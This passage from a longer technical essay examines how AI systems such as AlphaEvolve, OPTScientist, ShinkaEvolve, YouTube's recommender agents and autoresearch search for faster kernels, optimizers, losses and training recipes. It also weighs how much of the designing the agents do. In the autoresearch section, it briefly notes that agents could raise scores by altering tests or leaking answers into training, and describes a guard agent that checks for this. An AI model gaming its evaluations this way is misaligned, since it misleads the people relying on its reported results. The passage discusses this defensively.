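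2. The prompt sampler combines these programs, their scores and the instructions into a prompt. It can vary the wording at random, and it can add advice written by a language model, which evolves in a database of its own.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each of which gives a passage of the parent program and its replacement. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of quick ideas and the slower, more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
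4. Software applies the edits, and evaluators run the new program. They can start with small tests and give larger ones only to candidates that pass, much like the funnel that selected Lion.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older methods to keep its prompts varied, because always returning the top scorer would soon fill them with near-copies of one program. MAP-Elites sorts programs into classes and keeps the best in each, and an island model lets several populations evolve mostly separately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to kernels that compute on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as possible criteria for the classes.

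The white paper illustrates an edit with an image classifier that is 86.2% accurate. The model replaces three blocks of layers with six and Adam with AdamW, on the grounds that the network is too small and needs protection against overfitting.

### Why tile sizes matter

A chip does its arithmetic on numbers held in a small, fast memory. The full matrices are in a larger, slower memory, so a kernel cuts them into tiles, loads a few at a time, multiplies them and writes the result back. Tile size can change the running time considerably.

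The example is an invented chip that multiplies two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. Its fast memory holds 120,000 numbers. Each millisecond, it can move 10 million numbers between fast and slow memory while doing 1,000 multiplications of 128 by 128 blocks. Smaller blocks take just as long. The kernel builds up one tile of the result in fast memory by adding the products of matching tiles from the two inputs, then writes out the finished tile. The depth in the table is the number of columns of the first matrix, and rows of the second, that the kernel loads at a time.

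| Result tile | Depth | Fast memory used | Numbers moved | Block multiplications | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 100 | 30,000 | 21 million | 1,000 | 2.1 ms |
| 200 × 200 | 200 | 120,000 | 11 million | 1,000 | 1.1 ms |
| 250 × 250 | 100 | 112,500 | 9 million | 640 | 0.9 ms |
| 250 × 250 | 50 | 87,500 | 9 million | 1,280 | 1.28 ms |

Small tiles waste time on transfers because the kernel reloads the same input numbers for each result tile. The 200 × 200 tile fills the fast memory but does not divide evenly into blocks of 128. The tiling in the last row needs less memory than the one in the third but requires twice as many block multiplications. It could still be the better choice if a neighboring operation needed the memory.

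The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. An engineer can have software try many sizes, but has to repeat the search whenever the shape changes. Alternatively, the engineer can use a heuristic, a short function that takes the shape and returns tile sizes. Novikov and colleagues describe writing one by hand as a major bottleneck, because the engineer has to understand the multiplication unit, the memory needs of surrounding operations and the details of the compiler.

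*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on training with Huawei's Ascend chips, describes a solver that works much like the invented example. It counts transfers and instructions, multiplies each count by the clock cycles per operation, and identifies the step that limits the speed. Changing only the tiling cut the running time of a matrix multiplication by 6.55% on shapes common in language models. AlphaEvolve's evaluator instead timed the kernel on real TPUs. A timing includes effects that a formula might leave out, but it doesn't show why a kernel is slow.

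### What 23% and 1% imply

The engineers automatically collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. They used half of the shapes to score candidate heuristics during the search and held out the other half to check that the heuristic worked on shapes outside it. Novikov and colleagues report that the heuristic sped up the kernel by 23% on average over the existing expert-designed heuristic and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Google put the new heuristic into production.

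The two figures give an estimate of the kernel's share $f$ of training time. If "23%" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, then

$$0.23\,f = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 4.3\%.$$

If it means that the kernel does 23% more work per second, its running time falls by only 18.7%, and

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\Big) f = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 5.3\%.$$

Google's 1% figure is probably rounded. If the true figure were between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share of training time could be as low as 2% or as high as 8%. The calculation also assumes that the shapes occur about as often in training as they do in the average. On the central estimate, even a kernel that took no time would shorten training by only about 5%. A 1% saving still shortens a 100-day run by a day.

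The system also saved engineering time, although Google's accounts differ on how much. The white paper says the work used to take several months, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks. Both say it now takes days of automated experiments, a figure that presumably excludes the time people spend preparing the evaluator.

All of these figures come from Google. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the engineering gains impressive but wrote that Google had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth. He asked how much human time and computing the results had taken, and how many attempts with different settings had been made before them. Without the number of attempts, it is hard to tell how often the system would produce a gain of this size on another kernel.

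### FlashAttention

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, using weights from a table of scores with a row and a column for every token. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the table has about 1.07 billion entries and takes 4.3 GB at 32-bit precision, and a layer usually has many such tables.

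FlashAttention avoids storing the table by computing it in tiles. *AVO* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search for attention kernels on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, explains that the kernel keeps three running values for each row: the largest score so far, $m$; the sum of $e^{s-m}$ over the scores $s$; and the matching weighted sum of vectors. If a later tile contains a larger score $m'$, the kernel multiplies both sums by $e^{m-m'}$. At the end it divides the weighted sum of vectors by the sum of exponentials.

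Google's compiler, XLA, translates such a kernel into intermediate code that people rarely edit. AlphaEvolve edited this code directly and sped up the kernel by 32% ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement). It also sped up the steps before and after the kernel by 15%. The experiment used one configuration of a model that Google runs on GPUs for inference, so the speedup applies to answering requests with a trained model, not to training one.

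### Same product, different rounding

The search scored tiling heuristics by running time and used no measure of what Gemini learns. Gemini's loss function and optimizer still determine its training objective, and a new tiling should change only how much computing time training takes.

Novikov and colleagues say that the kernel stays correct "by construction". The heuristic returns tile sizes, and every tiling of the matrices gives the same product in exact arithmetic. A bad heuristic could slow the kernel but not make it mathematically wrong, provided that the rest of the kernel handles every tile size correctly.

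Because chips round their results, the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A new tiling can regroup sums in this way, so two training runs that differ only in tiling may end with slightly different weights. Changing the order of the data has a similar and usually larger effect, and there's no obvious reason for regrouping to push the model in any particular direction.

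The attention kernel needed stronger checks because AlphaEvolve could change the computation itself. Software compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Random tests can miss rare failures. For example, a kernel that left out the running maximum would pass on ordinary scores but overflow in 32-bit arithmetic once a score exceeded about 88.7, the same limit that probably caused DiscoPOP's collapse.

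### An evolved optimizer for finding algorithms

AlphaEvolve has also rewritten the optimizer, loss function and initialization in a program that searches for ways to multiply small matrices. The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Strassen found a way that takes seven, one of which is $(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22})$. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

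Any method of this kind corresponds to a sum

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r,$$

where $T$ is a fixed table of 4,096 zeros and ones that encodes 4 × 4 matrix multiplication. Each term is one multiplication. The list $u_r$ gives the combination of entries from the first matrix, $v_r$ the combination from the second, and $w_r$ the entries of the answer that use the product. With $R = 48$ there are 2,304 unknown numbers. A program can start them at random and reduce the squared difference between the two sides by gradient descent, so the search is a small training run.

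The people running the search supplied a standard program of this kind, with Adam, a random initializer and the squared difference as the loss. Fitness was the smallest number of terms that worked and the share of random starts that reached it. After 15 mutations, the program included these changes:

| Part | Change |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW instead of Adam; random noise on the numbers after each step; a soft limit on their size that tightens and loosens every 2,000 steps |
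| Initialization | starting numbers one fifth as large |
| Loss | noise in the target; random replacement of some numbers; a pull towards whole and half numbers; a penalty on large numbers |

The evaluator rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that a successful answer was exact. In the prompt, people had asked for near-integer values, and the new loss term follows that request. According to a comment in the code, the term encourages multiples of one half.

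In the common case of a purely real number, the term in the printed code pushes the number away from the halves it is supposed to encourage, although the rest of the loss can hold it there. The numbers are complex, and one part of the term measures the distance to the nearest multiple of one half for the real and imaginary parts separately, then keeps the smaller distance. When the imaginary part is zero, that distance is always zero. This leaves only the other part, which measures the distance to the nearest whole number and is largest at exactly one half. As with GPT-4's comment on DiscoPOP, the stated reason was sensible and the code only partly carried it out, but the changed program still worked.

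The evolved programs reduced the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For 4 × 4 matrices with complex entries, they found a method with 48 multiplications, which Google described as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. Unlike a score from a language model, this result is easy to verify by multiplying out the terms and comparing them with $T$.

The 48-multiplication method is separate from the faster Gemini kernel, whose tiling heuristic left the multiplication itself unchanged. Davis also doubted that the method had much practical value. It uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and a complex multiplication takes three real ones, so multiplying two real matrices would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications.

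### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report from May, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In 2025, its main result in chip design was removing unnecessary bits from a circuit, which other design software had also caught independently. According to the 2026 report, Google has since built a more unusual circuit design into its next TPUs. AlphaEvolve also found better cache replacement policies in two days, a task that had taken people months. These policies decide what data to discard from fast memory. The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training kernels.

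A list of successes doesn't show how often the system fails to beat people. Slides from the LLVM compiler project (2025) include some less striking results. One search, for a rule about when to copy a function's code into its caller, cut a performance loss from 33% to 0.2%. Another, for a rule that allocates fast storage, cut a loss from 0.55% to 0.15%. Both results were on par with the manual rules, according to the slides. An early result on XLA, however, was 7% better than the manual rules.

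Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026. As Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, a customer supplies the starting program and runs the evaluator on machines of its choice. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the system to write GPU kernels for its Frontier supercomputer. These kernels mix high- and low-precision arithmetic, so the laboratory's evaluator both times them and checks them against rules for numerical accuracy.

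### Kernel searches elsewhere

Meta's system, which the company describes in *KernelEvolve* (2025), writes kernels for the models that rank its advertisements. It works on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on Meta's own chip, MTIA. The language models include Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own. Each kernel is a node in a tree, and the search chooses which nodes to develop further. Its fitness is

$$F = \frac{t_{\text{PyTorch}}}{t_{\text{new}}},$$

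the running time of compiled code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, divided by that of the new kernel. A kernel that fails to compile or differs too much from the reference results scores zero. Other rules forbid the language model from simply calling a ready-made library, which could be fast without being a new kernel.

People also wrote at least 100 documents about the hardware for the system to consult. These matter most for MTIA, Meta's own chip, because public training data contains little about it. Without the documents, the language models wrote code for ordinary GPUs that failed or gave wrong results on MTIA.

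A kernel on MTIA can also change the mathematics and still pass a test. The chip's fast instruction for GELU, a common activation function, looks the answer up in a table, and Meta's documentation warns that this may reduce accuracy. Regrouping a sum gives errors that vary with the data, but a table gives the same error for the same input every time, and a model could adapt to it during training. When fitness is speed, any error within the tolerance is not penalized. The people who set the tolerance therefore decide how far the trained model may drift, even if they think of the tolerance as a testing detail.

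Papers on other kernel searches report much larger gains than Google's 23%. *Xe-Forge* (2026) uses language models to write kernels for Intel GPUs, and *JAXBench* (2026) is a set of 50 kernel tasks for TPUs.

| Work | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's tiling heuristic | the experts' heuristic | 23% |
| *KernelEvolve*, various kernels | compiled PyTorch code | 1.25 to 17 times as fast |
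| *Xe-Forge*, its nine largest gains | PyTorch or its compiler, whichever was faster | 9 to 82 times |
| *JAXBench*, best result on each of five kernels | XLA | 1.44 to 9.62 times |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. PyTorch runs many operations one after another and stores the intermediate results, and Xe-Forge attributes its largest gains to merging such operations and avoiding repeated work. Meta's 17-fold gain was on MTIA, for the backward pass of RMSNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's numbers. On TPUs, the best JAXBench result for RMSNorm was 1.44 times as fast as XLA's code. A more useful comparison with AlphaEvolve is Meta's claim that its kernels are competitive with those of its experts and take hours instead of weeks to develop.

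On JAXBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 144 attempts at each of the five kernels. With independent attempts, it produced a correct version of only one kernel, although two other methods found correct versions of all five. A tiling search avoids this problem because its kernels are correct by construction, but it can't discover that two operations should be combined.

### Who decided what

For the tiling heuristic, the six design decisions divide as follows.

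| Decision | People | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | allowed changes to the tile sizes but not to the multiplication | none |
| Starting point | the initial program | the earlier programs that later ones built on |
| Proposals | the instructions | every edit |
| Fitness | running time on TPUs, for shapes that users needed | none |
| Choice of winner | the division into search and held-out shapes | the scores |
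| Simplification and adoption | the decision to use it for Gemini | none |

Gemini could plan edits across a whole file, so it contributed more to the proposals than random mutation did in the search for Lion. People still did nearly everything else, and defining the fitness function can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Kernels need less of this work because speed is easy to define and the old kernel provides correct outputs to check against.

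Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest training pipelines. Over three weeks the system tried nearly 6,000 programs, and Klarna says the result doubled the training speed and improved the model. The changes included deep rewrites of the architecture, so Klarna could no longer check the new model by whether it matched the old one. It had to decide what counted as a better model, and the rewrites could change any quality its tests didn't measure.

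## Agents that rewrite optimizers, losses and training recipes, 2025 to 2026

Klarna's run changed several parts of a training pipeline at once, which few earlier searches could do. The search for Lion could rewrite only one function, and GPT-4 wrote preference losses for an otherwise fixed recipe. In newer systems, the language model works as an agent that repeatedly reads the training code and past results, chooses the next experiment, edits the code and starts a training run. One experiment may change the optimizer, and the next may change the batch size or the architecture.

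Agents now make some choices that only people used to make, such as the order of experiments. Their results are also harder to interpret, because a better score can come from a new rule, a better learning rate, or a well-known method that the original code lacked.

### OPTScientist's language for optimizers

The agents in OPTScientist can change only the optimizer, which they must write in a small language made for the purpose. A program declares its constants and stored variables and ends with a line that defines the update. The operators include signs, averages over rows or blocks of a matrix, and "polar", which produces Muon's step. A simplified Muon takes four lines. Li and colleagues restricted the language because freely written code often fails or is hard to interpret. Their compiler rejects faulty programs before any training, such as one that applies "polar" to a vector.

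Four agents share a record of all earlier candidates. The Theorist reads it and writes a hypothesis, and the Designer turns the hypothesis into several programs. The Engineer compiles and tests them, and may repair a program using the compiler's error message. The Reviewer scores the results and decides whether the language needs a new operator. Candidates train models of about 50, 96, 201 and 514 million weights in turn, and the largest model counts most in the score.

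The winning optimizer, Reduced-State MAGMA-RowNorm (RS-MR), is a modified Muon. It keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and computes

$$\tilde u = \frac{\text{polar}(\text{rownorm}(m))}{\alpha}, \qquad U = s\,a\,\tilde u,$$

where $U$ is the update, $\alpha$ is a damping factor, and $s$ and $a$ are gates between 0 and 1, with one value of each for every block of the matrix.

Row normalization scales all rows of $m$ to the same length before the polar operation. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose rows of the averaged gradient are (10, 10) and (0, 1). These rows are 45° apart, but the rows of a polar step must be at right angles, so the operation has to turn them by 45° in total. Muon turns the long row by 3° and the short one by 42°. RS-MR turns each by 22.5°, so the neuron with the small gradient gets a step that follows its own gradient more closely. However, the full step's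 predicted reduction in the loss is about 6% smaller than Muon's.

The fast gate $a$ compares the proposed step with the newest gradient:

$$a = \sigma\big(\cos(\tilde u, g)/0.15\big).$$

A block whose step has a cosine of 0.3 with the gradient gets a gate of 0.88, and a block with a cosine of −0.3 gets 0.12, so the first moves about seven times as far. The slow gate $s$ averages a similar comparison over time. Like Lion, RS-MR gives the newest gradient extra influence over a step that mostly follows older ones.

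The damping factor does much less than its description suggests. Li and colleagues added it to prevent excessive updates, and it is

$$\alpha = 1 + 0.3\,\sigma\big(\text{rms}(m^2)/0.1\big).$$

The root mean square can't be negative, so the sigmoid is at least 0.5 and $\alpha$ lies between 1.15 and 1.3. In a large model, the entries of $m$ are usually so small that $\alpha$ stays at 1.15, which is equivalent to a slightly lower learning rate.

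### A small margin over Muon

Li and colleagues compared RS-MR with other optimizers on nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open code for training a small chat model. Each run trained a model with 1.1 billion weights for 3,000 steps on about 3.15 billion tokens. They scored each model by the number of bits it uses to encode each byte of unseen text.

| Optimizer | Bits per byte | Optimizer memory |
|---|---|---|
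| RS-MR | 0.7984 | 1,913 MB |
| Muon | 0.8029 | 1,906 MB |
| AdamW | 0.8984 | 3,812 MB |
| Lion | 0.9201 | 1,906 MB |

RS-MR beat AdamW by 11% and Muon by 0.57%. Muon, which a person devised in 2024, accounts for about 95% of the improvement over AdamW. All the other optimizers in the comparison also used AdamW to update the embeddings and other weights for which a matrix rule makes little sense.

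The gain over Muon is probably real on this benchmark, since RS-MR was ahead at every checkpoint and nine other discovered programs beat Muon. But Li and colleagues chose RS-MR and measured its lead on the same benchmark, so the benchmark was not a held-out task. They report one result for each optimizer, with no spread over random seeds. The gates make every update smaller, and the shared settings they list do not include a separate learning rate search for each optimizer. Running Muon with a lower learning rate would show how much of the 0.57% gain comes from smaller updates.

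It is also unclear which search found the rule. Li and colleagues credit the four agents in the main text, but in the appendix they label RS-MR and the nine runners-up as discoveries of OpenEvolve, an existing program that evolves code with a language model. OpenEvolve may have run inside the larger loop, in which case the hypotheses and reviews may have contributed little.

No one has derived an objective for RS-MR, and Li and colleagues say the reason for its gain over Muon is still an open question. The Frank-Wolfe argument for Muon doesn't apply to RS-MR, because RS-MR's gates weaken some blocks and not others.

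### A balancing loss for mixtures of experts

Many large language models divide some of their layers into small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts, so the model computes only part of the layer for that token. A router trained only to predict text can end up sending most tokens to the same few experts, so developers add a balancing loss during training.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, searched for a better one with a system that, like AlphaEvolve, uses language models to revise programs. Lange had also worked on DiscoPOP. The search started from a balancing loss that several popular open models use and added a second term:

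$$L = \frac{N}{L_n}\sum_{\ell}\sum_i f_{\ell,i}\,P_{\ell,i} \;+\; \frac{0.1}{L_n}\sum_{\ell} s_\ell \sum_i \max(0,\ \tau - f_{\ell,i}).$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $L_n$ the number of layers, $f_{\ell,i}$ the share of tokens that expert $i$ in layer $\ell$ receives, and $P_{\ell,i}$ the router's average probability for that expert. The first term is large when the router favors experts that are already busy. The second is a charge for every expert whose share falls below the floor $\tau = 0.064/N$. The multiplier is

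$$s_\ell = 0.5 + \Big(1 - \frac{H(P_\ell)}{\log N}\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the router's probabilities, so the charge grows when the router concentrates on a few experts.

With 64 experts, as in the search, $\tau$ is 0.001. A fair share is 1/64, so the penalty applies only to experts that get less than 6.4% of a fair share. Lange and his colleagues describe the term as a safety net for nearly unused experts, because the first term can look balanced while a few experts get almost nothing.

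Judging by its formula, the new term seems to be a weak safety net. If four of the 64 experts get no tokens and the other 60 share them equally, the first term rises from 1 to 1.067, while the new term adds about 0.0002, or 1/300 of that rise. If $f$ counts the router's actual choices, as it usually does, a small change in the router's weights usually leaves $f$ unchanged, so no gradient passes through it. The new term could then affect the router only through $s_\ell$, by making the router's probabilities more even overall, and would not target the experts that get too few tokens.

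The fitness score was the final prediction loss plus the total deviation of the experts' shares from an even split. Four idle experts add 0.125 to that score but, with the usual weight of 0.01 on the balancing loss, only 0.0007 to the training loss. The score therefore strongly rewarded better balance. The search ran for only 30 iterations, each of which trained a model with 556 million weights on about 2 billion tokens.

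Lange and colleagues tested the new loss by training a model with 2.7 billion parameters on nearly 30 billion tokens, using three weights for the balancing loss. They report a consistent advantage over the original loss in perplexity and on seven benchmarks, and a larger one when the balancing loss had more weight. The advantage held in a test much larger than the search, which is good evidence against meta-overfitting. But the new term is so small that ruling out chance would require repeated runs with and without it.

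### An agent that changes YouTube's recommender

In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) at YouTube gave Gemini agents a model that ranks videos on the watch page. The model estimates the long-term value of showing a video and learns from logs of what users did.

An offline agent proposes changes and trains the resulting models. Its three roles cover the optimizer, the architecture and the reward (the formula that turns a user's behavior into the value the model learns to predict). Each role edits about ten lines of a roughly thousand-line model definition. An online agent then ranks the candidates daily, gives the best a share of real traffic and stops experiments that look unpromising. Both agents read and add to a shared journal of results.

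For the optimizer, the agent replaced Adagrad, at a learning rate of 0.1, with RMSprop at 0.005. Adagrad divides each gradient by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so its steps keep shrinking. If gradients stay the same size, its step after $n$ updates is $0.1/\sqrt{n}$, which falls below RMSprop's after 400 updates and is 50 times smaller after a million. RMSprop divides by the root of a running average of squared gradients and keeps adapting, which is useful when new videos arrive every day. The agent then changed the batch size, the number of passes over the data and other settings, and made training four times faster, then later doubled the speed again.

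The table gives the change in two live metrics, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | All of YouTube, % | Watch page, % |
|---|---|---|
| RMSprop for Adagrad | +0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training 4 times faster | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training another 2 times faster | +0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated layers | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) |
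| Refined gates | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17 (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |

These gains are small but typical of the field. On average, they were larger than those from 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the other. The measured gains are probably somewhat too high because they come from the winners among many candidates. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, excluding compute for the training runs.

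### When offline loss and live results disagree

The system screens optimizers and architectures by their loss on logged data. The loss definition stays the same, so the scores are comparable, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee better recommendations. If two videos are worth 0.50 and 0.52 to a user, a model that predicts 0.52 and 0.50 has a tiny error but ranks them in the wrong order. A model that predicts 0.30 and 0.40 has a squared error almost 70 times larger but ranks them correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the offline agent the live results, to steer it away from changes that had looked promising offline but failed with real users.

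Comparing losses makes no sense when the agent changes the reward, because some rewards are easier to predict than others. If 1% of videos shown get a click, a model that always predicts 1% has an average log loss of 0.056. If half of viewers watch to the end, a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. The agent could therefore lower its loss by choosing a rarer event. For rewards, the system instead measures how well the model's predictions correlate with behavior such as long watches. The online agent tuned the reward's constants on live traffic, with no offline score. In two weeks it found settings that improved both live metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months.

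The two live metrics can also conflict. The refined gates clearly improved the watch page, but the YouTube-wide figure was slightly negative, which can happen when a page takes attention from other parts of the site. The conflict is less clear for the first speedup. Wang and colleagues say it did not hurt business metrics, but its interval for YouTube as a whole extends to −0.05%, a loss that would cancel most of the gain from RMSprop.

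### Autoresearch

Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. A person writes instructions in a plain-text file, and a general coding agent edits about 630 lines of training code. Each experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, then the agent checks the score and keeps or discards the change (Garry's List, *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*).

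Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The search used a 12-layer model. According to Blockchain News, the improvements also worked on a 24-layer model, where together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The changes included a multiplier that sharpens the attention scores and regularization for the value embeddings, which are extra token vectors that feed into attention.

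The test on a larger model is the strongest evidence, because five-minute runs favor changes that speed up early training. A run by the software company Red Hat (2026) shows how the time limit influences the search. Over 20 hours, its agent found that reducing the batch size from 128 to 96, which fits more steps into five minutes, consistently beat using a larger model. The smaller batch may be a poor choice for a run of several weeks, where gradient noise can matter more than the number of steps. But the agent also found, as Karpathy's had, that weight decay on the value embeddings helped.

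An agent with one GPU usually tries one change at a time and builds on whatever works. SkyPilot, which sells software for running such jobs, gave an agent 16 GPUs. The agent switched to testing 10 to 13 combinations at once, and it screened ideas on slower chips before checking the best on faster ones. It took about 8 hours to reach a loss that a simulated one-GPU agent took 72 hours to reach. The parallel version used more computing, about 128 GPU-hours compared with 72.

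Critics called autoresearch a rediscovery of AutoML. Karpathy replied that older searches were far weaker because they lacked a language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. He also acknowledged on the discussion site Hacker News that, without more specific instructions, the agent defaults to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning". In a second round, he told the agent to take ideas from modded-nanogpt, a public project for fast training, and the best ideas of that round depended on this direction. The agent added new architecture code, including a skip connection, and the time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours.

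Other systems give the agent more to edit. *AutoSOTA* starts from a published paper and has to find and repair the code before improving it. It reports beating the original results of 105 papers by nearly 10% on average, in about five hours per paper. An agent that can edit a whole project can also raise its score by changing the test or leaking the answers into training, so one of the system's eight agents only looks for invalid gains. *automodel* (Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler precaution. Its written instructions for coding agents require a final check that played no part in the search. If the result leads to further changes, the instructions don't allow that check to be reused as independent evidence.

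### Public records and Anthropic's own test

Few of these results have a fair human comparison. One exception is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, classified the contest's 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6.

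Four of the records credit an AI agent along with a person. Among other things, the agents improved two kernels, changed how training spreads over several chips, and adjusted a learning-rate floor. METR rated none of them as deep, but four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR notes that the records look much like recent human ones. One of the systems, Station, also found that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for months, which people had missed. Nobody has published how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents.

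The speedrun idea that reached frontier-scale models is Muon, a hand-designed optimizer used in both GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. METR reports no such adoption for the agents' records. In June 2026, the company Recursive claimed the best results on nanochat, the speedrun and kernel benchmarks with a single system. The results come from the system's own developers, and CLS (2026) called them preliminary in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*.

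Anthropic runs a related test in which its models speed up code that trains a small model. The average speedup, which is self-reported, was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The score is a ratio of running times, so it measures engineering skill and depends on how slow the original code was. A lab's own training code has much less room for improvement because engineers have already tuned it. The rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence of progress than either number alone, but the test doesn't measure whether a model could invent something like Muon.

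### New rules, tuned constants and borrowed methods

The table sorts the changes by where they came from.

| Case | Tuned constants | Known methods | New rule or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTScientist | strengths of the gates and damping | Muon's step, row normalization, block gates | their combination |
| ShinkaEvolve | the floor and its weight | the original balancing loss | the charge below the floor |
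| YouTube | learning rate, batch size, reward constants | RMSprop, gated layers | a new factor in the reward |
| Autoresearch | many of the first 20 changes | ideas from modded-nanogpt | new architecture code |

RMSprop was already a standard alternative when Bello and colleagues used it as a baseline in 2017. The YouTube agent contributed by testing it on a system whose optimizer had stayed the same because tuning took a lot of resources. On a second YouTube page, the agents again made gains with two known methods, the FTRL optimizer and the Wide & Deep architecture. The architecture raised that page's metric by 1.10%, a far larger gain than any change produced on the first page.

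Language models seem to prefer such changes unless their instructions say otherwise. Wang and colleagues' agent proposed a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11, until they told it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation. Tuning is a sensible way for an agent to improve a neglected system, since it takes little effort and is likely to work. The number of successful experiments is therefore a poor measure of invention.

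### The agents' share of the decisions

| Decision | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | the compiler, the editable files and components | small new operators in OPTScientist |
| Starting point | working code and seed programs | the best earlier results |
| Proposals | instructions, examples, projects to consult | hypotheses, code, constants, order of experiments |
| Fitness | validation loss, balance, live metrics | the reward that YouTube's model learns |
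| Choice of winner | selection rules, review of live results | which YouTube candidates get live traffic |
| Simplification and adoption | the decision to launch or publish | none |

Some of the agents' work fits the definition of goal-directed design better than GPT-4's preference losses did. Before writing a reward, the YouTube agent queries user logs to test a hypothesis about users, such as that they watch shared videos for longer. Such a hypothesis is more informative than a prediction of a higher score, because the hypothesis can be wrong even if the new reward raises the metrics.

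Most of the changes leave the training objective alone. RMSprop minimizes the same loss as Adagrad did, and the autoresearch agent tries to reach a low loss after five minutes. The new reward for YouTube's model does change the objective. The agent multiplied the existing formula by a factor that reflects whether the user is actively engaging with the site. The published version hides the signal, but the factor starts at 1 and falls towards a floor as some logged quantity grows, so it seems to discount viewing without activity. The agent chose the behavior that the model now learns to encourage, although people chose the live metrics used to judge whether the reward was an improvement.

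## Whether the language model or the search does the designing

When an agent improves training code, the improvement may come from the language model or from the outer loop around it. The model may predict what a change will do, which would be goal-directed design, or it may recall a published method. It may also just guess, with selection turning many guesses into one good program. In 2026 several groups ran experiments that help distinguish these possibilities. Most used mathematical puzzles and programming contests, where a trial takes little compute, so the results apply to training recipes only by analogy.

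### What changes during a run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six mathematical tasks and ten contest problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds. They kept every prompt, program and score, so they could rerun any step.

A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels mostly agreed with those of people who independently labeled 200 edits. Changes to a constant were the most common type, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Adding a software library multiplied the odds of a gain by 3.6, and changing the program's architecture multiplied them by 1.55. The library figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 104 edits and was the one label that failed the comparison with people. If it holds up, it is evidence for recall,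 since the model mainly has to know that the library exists.

About 30% of the added lines of code were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. The share grew in 118 of the 121 runs. Somebody who had deleted a line for a reason would seldom restore it so soon, so this looks more like trial and error than design. The 30% probably overstates the waste, because it includes trivial lines and sensible returns to an older version.

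Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of a mathematical run's progress came from better constants. They took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their constants, trying 24 settings for each program with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses past trials to choose the next. The program improved in 22 of 36 cases. Of the 15 programs whose tuned scores they compared with the best score of the entire run, 13 matched or beat it. On one task, placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, a run reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while a tuned program from the middle of that run reached 0.886. The language models had found workable structures early and then used much of their budget on tuning that a simple solver does better.

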